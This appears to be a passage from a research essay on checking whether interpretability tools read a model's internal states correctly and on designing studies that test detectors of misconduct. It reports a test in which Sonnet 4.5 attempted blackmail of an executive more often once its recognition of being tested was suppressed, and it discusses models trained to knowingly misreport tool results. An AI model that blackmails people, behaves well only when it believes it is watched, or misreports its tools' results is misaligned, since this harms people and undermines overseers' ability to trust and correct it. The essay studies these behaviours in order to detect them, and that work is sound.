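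A developer knows what data a model was trained on and in what order, and can compare versions from before and after a training stage. Gurnee and colleagues compared a production model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They gave both versions a message from a user whose pain had gone after they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the message was still being processed, the lens ranked "unsafe" and "dangerous" highest for the trained version, and "pain" and "feels" highest for the base version. The same pattern appeared in small sets of 7 to 10 prompts.

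Training records can therefore confirm that a reading reflects something a training stage introduced, but not exactly what the model believes, because models don't learn everything in their training data, as earlier experiments with implanted false facts showed. In ordinary training, tracing a flaw to particular examples among billions is also hard, and most outside researchers don't have access to the records.

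#### Predictions confirmed by intervention

If a reading is correct, changing the part of the activation behind it should change the model's answer in a predictable way. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Such a success could have other explanations. For example, the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8". The researchers therefore also swapped the answers directly, which took effect later in the network than swapping the animals. The model does seem to identify the animal before it works out the number of legs.

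The lens is also built from effects on the model's output, so its directions can be expected to influence the output. For a more independent test, the team estimated a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without the lens, and split each direction into a small part that the lens can express and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part changed 61% of the answers as predicted, while swapping the remainder changed 28%.

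Even a correct reading may not explain what the model is doing. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in Spanish. An intervention therefore confirms a reading only for the task it was run on.

The lens can also miss information that the model has. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have had some estimate of their length. Yet numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a piece of information or has no hidden intentions.

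Interventions can also put the model into a state that never arises naturally. In a test that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, researchers removed directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation" from the model's activations. The model then said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. This suggests that the model had held back because it recognised the test. Such experiments need a control that removes equally large but unrelated parts of the activations, since general damage can also change behaviour.

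#### Agreement between tools

One tool's findings can serve as an answer key for testing another, but an imperfect one. Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent six transcripts and 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been thinking, with correct answers based on findings from the natural language autoencoder. The agent did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the autoencoder on four of the transcripts. On a transcript in which the model unexpectedly answered in Russian, it scored 6.0 out of 10 with the lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder.

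The lower score doesn't show that the lens was wrong, because the scoring assumes that the autoencoder was right. The autoencoder had indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the start, and the lens showed no sign of this. The autoencoder's finding may be real or spurious. Agreement between tools is useful for choosing cases to investigate, but it can't replace the other three sources.

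### Designing a transfer study

A proper transfer study would combine these sources and score the same methods on synthetic and real cases. For example, a developer might want to know which method best detects when a model knowingly misreports a tool's result.

To collect real cases, researchers can give a production model a calculator that sometimes returns a wrong number, and keep the transcripts in which the model reports a different number from the one returned, which proves the misreport. To check that it wasn't a slip, they can copy the conversation up to that point and ask the model several times what the calculator returned. If the model consistently gives what the calculator actually returned, it had the information. Intervening on the number the model computed itself should then change the number it reports. The researchers would keep cases that pass at least two of these checks,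 and add honest reports and accidental copying errors as controls.

The synthetic cases would come from model organisms trained to misreport results. They would vary in the ways suggested earlier for randomized benchmarks and would have to pass the realism checks. Each method would score every case for how likely it is that the model knowingly misreported results. Computing AUROC separately for the synthetic and frontier cases would put all methods on the same scale.

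The test should compare serious candidates, such as probes with different designs and training data, several lenses, SAE latents and activation oracles. Five variants of one probe add much less information than five different methods. The test should also include a language model that reads only the transcript, to show whether access to activations helps. The researchers should fix every setting, including the alarm threshold, before they see a real score, because rankings and thresholds can transfer differently.

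Confirmed cases will be scarce, so they should be used first for testing and only then for training. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) offers some hope that probes can learn from very few positive examples if negative ones are plentiful. But one of its test tasks was spam detection, which is much easier for a language model than recognising a new kind of misconduct.

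#### Repeating the study at several sizes

Only a developer can run the whole study on a closed frontier model, but anyone can run it on smaller open ones. A series might use models with 2, 8 and 70 billion parameters from one family, followed by the frontier model. At each size, the researchers refit every method and compare its real score with three possible predictors:

- its score on model organisms of the same size
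- its score on organisms built from the smallest model
- its score on real cases from the next smaller model

The second predictor matters because small organisms take few resources to build. The third may predict best. In MIB, the ranking of circuit-finding methods on one real model usually predicted the ranking on another better than the ranking on the planted network did. If the same holds here, developers should spend more effort on checking cases in mid-sized models and less on building organisms.

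#### How many methods and cases

The number of methods limits what the study can show. If the observed correlation between synthetic and real scores is 0.8, Fisher's transformation gives these approximate 95% intervals:

| Methods | Interval for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

Testing eight methods would not be enough to tell whether the benchmark is nearly useless or almost perfect. Twenty would show that it has real value, and that is probably close to the most distinct methods a team could assemble.

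Showing that the correlation changes with model size is harder. Suppose it is truly 0.8 at 8 billion parameters and 0.5 on the frontier model. A study that tested different methods at each size would need about 55 methods per size to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Using the same methods at every size should reduce this number, by an amount that depends on how similar their scores are across sizes. A study with 20 methods that finds no significant change has therefore not shown that the correlation holds.

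Noise from testing on too few real cases tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is. If methods are right about 80% of the time and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.78 with 200 cases and 0.60 with 50. Testing all methods on the same cases cancels some of this noise.

A developer who only wants to choose one tool can also calculate the cost of trusting the benchmark:

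cost = best real score − real score of the method that did best on the benchmark

If the best tool has a real AUROC of 0.85 and the benchmark's winner has 0.83, the winner's shortfall is 0.02, even if the benchmark ranks the other tools badly. In both the Beam and the Gemini comparisons, the tool that won the easier test also won the harder one, so the shortfall was zero. Researchers can calculate the shortfall at every model size, and a steady rise would be a warning even when the correlations are too imprecise to compare.

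In the most convincing version, the researchers would finish the smaller models, then publish a prediction of which method will win on the frontier model and what score it will reach, before scoring the real cases. With 20 equally plausible methods, a guess about the winner would be right one time in 20.
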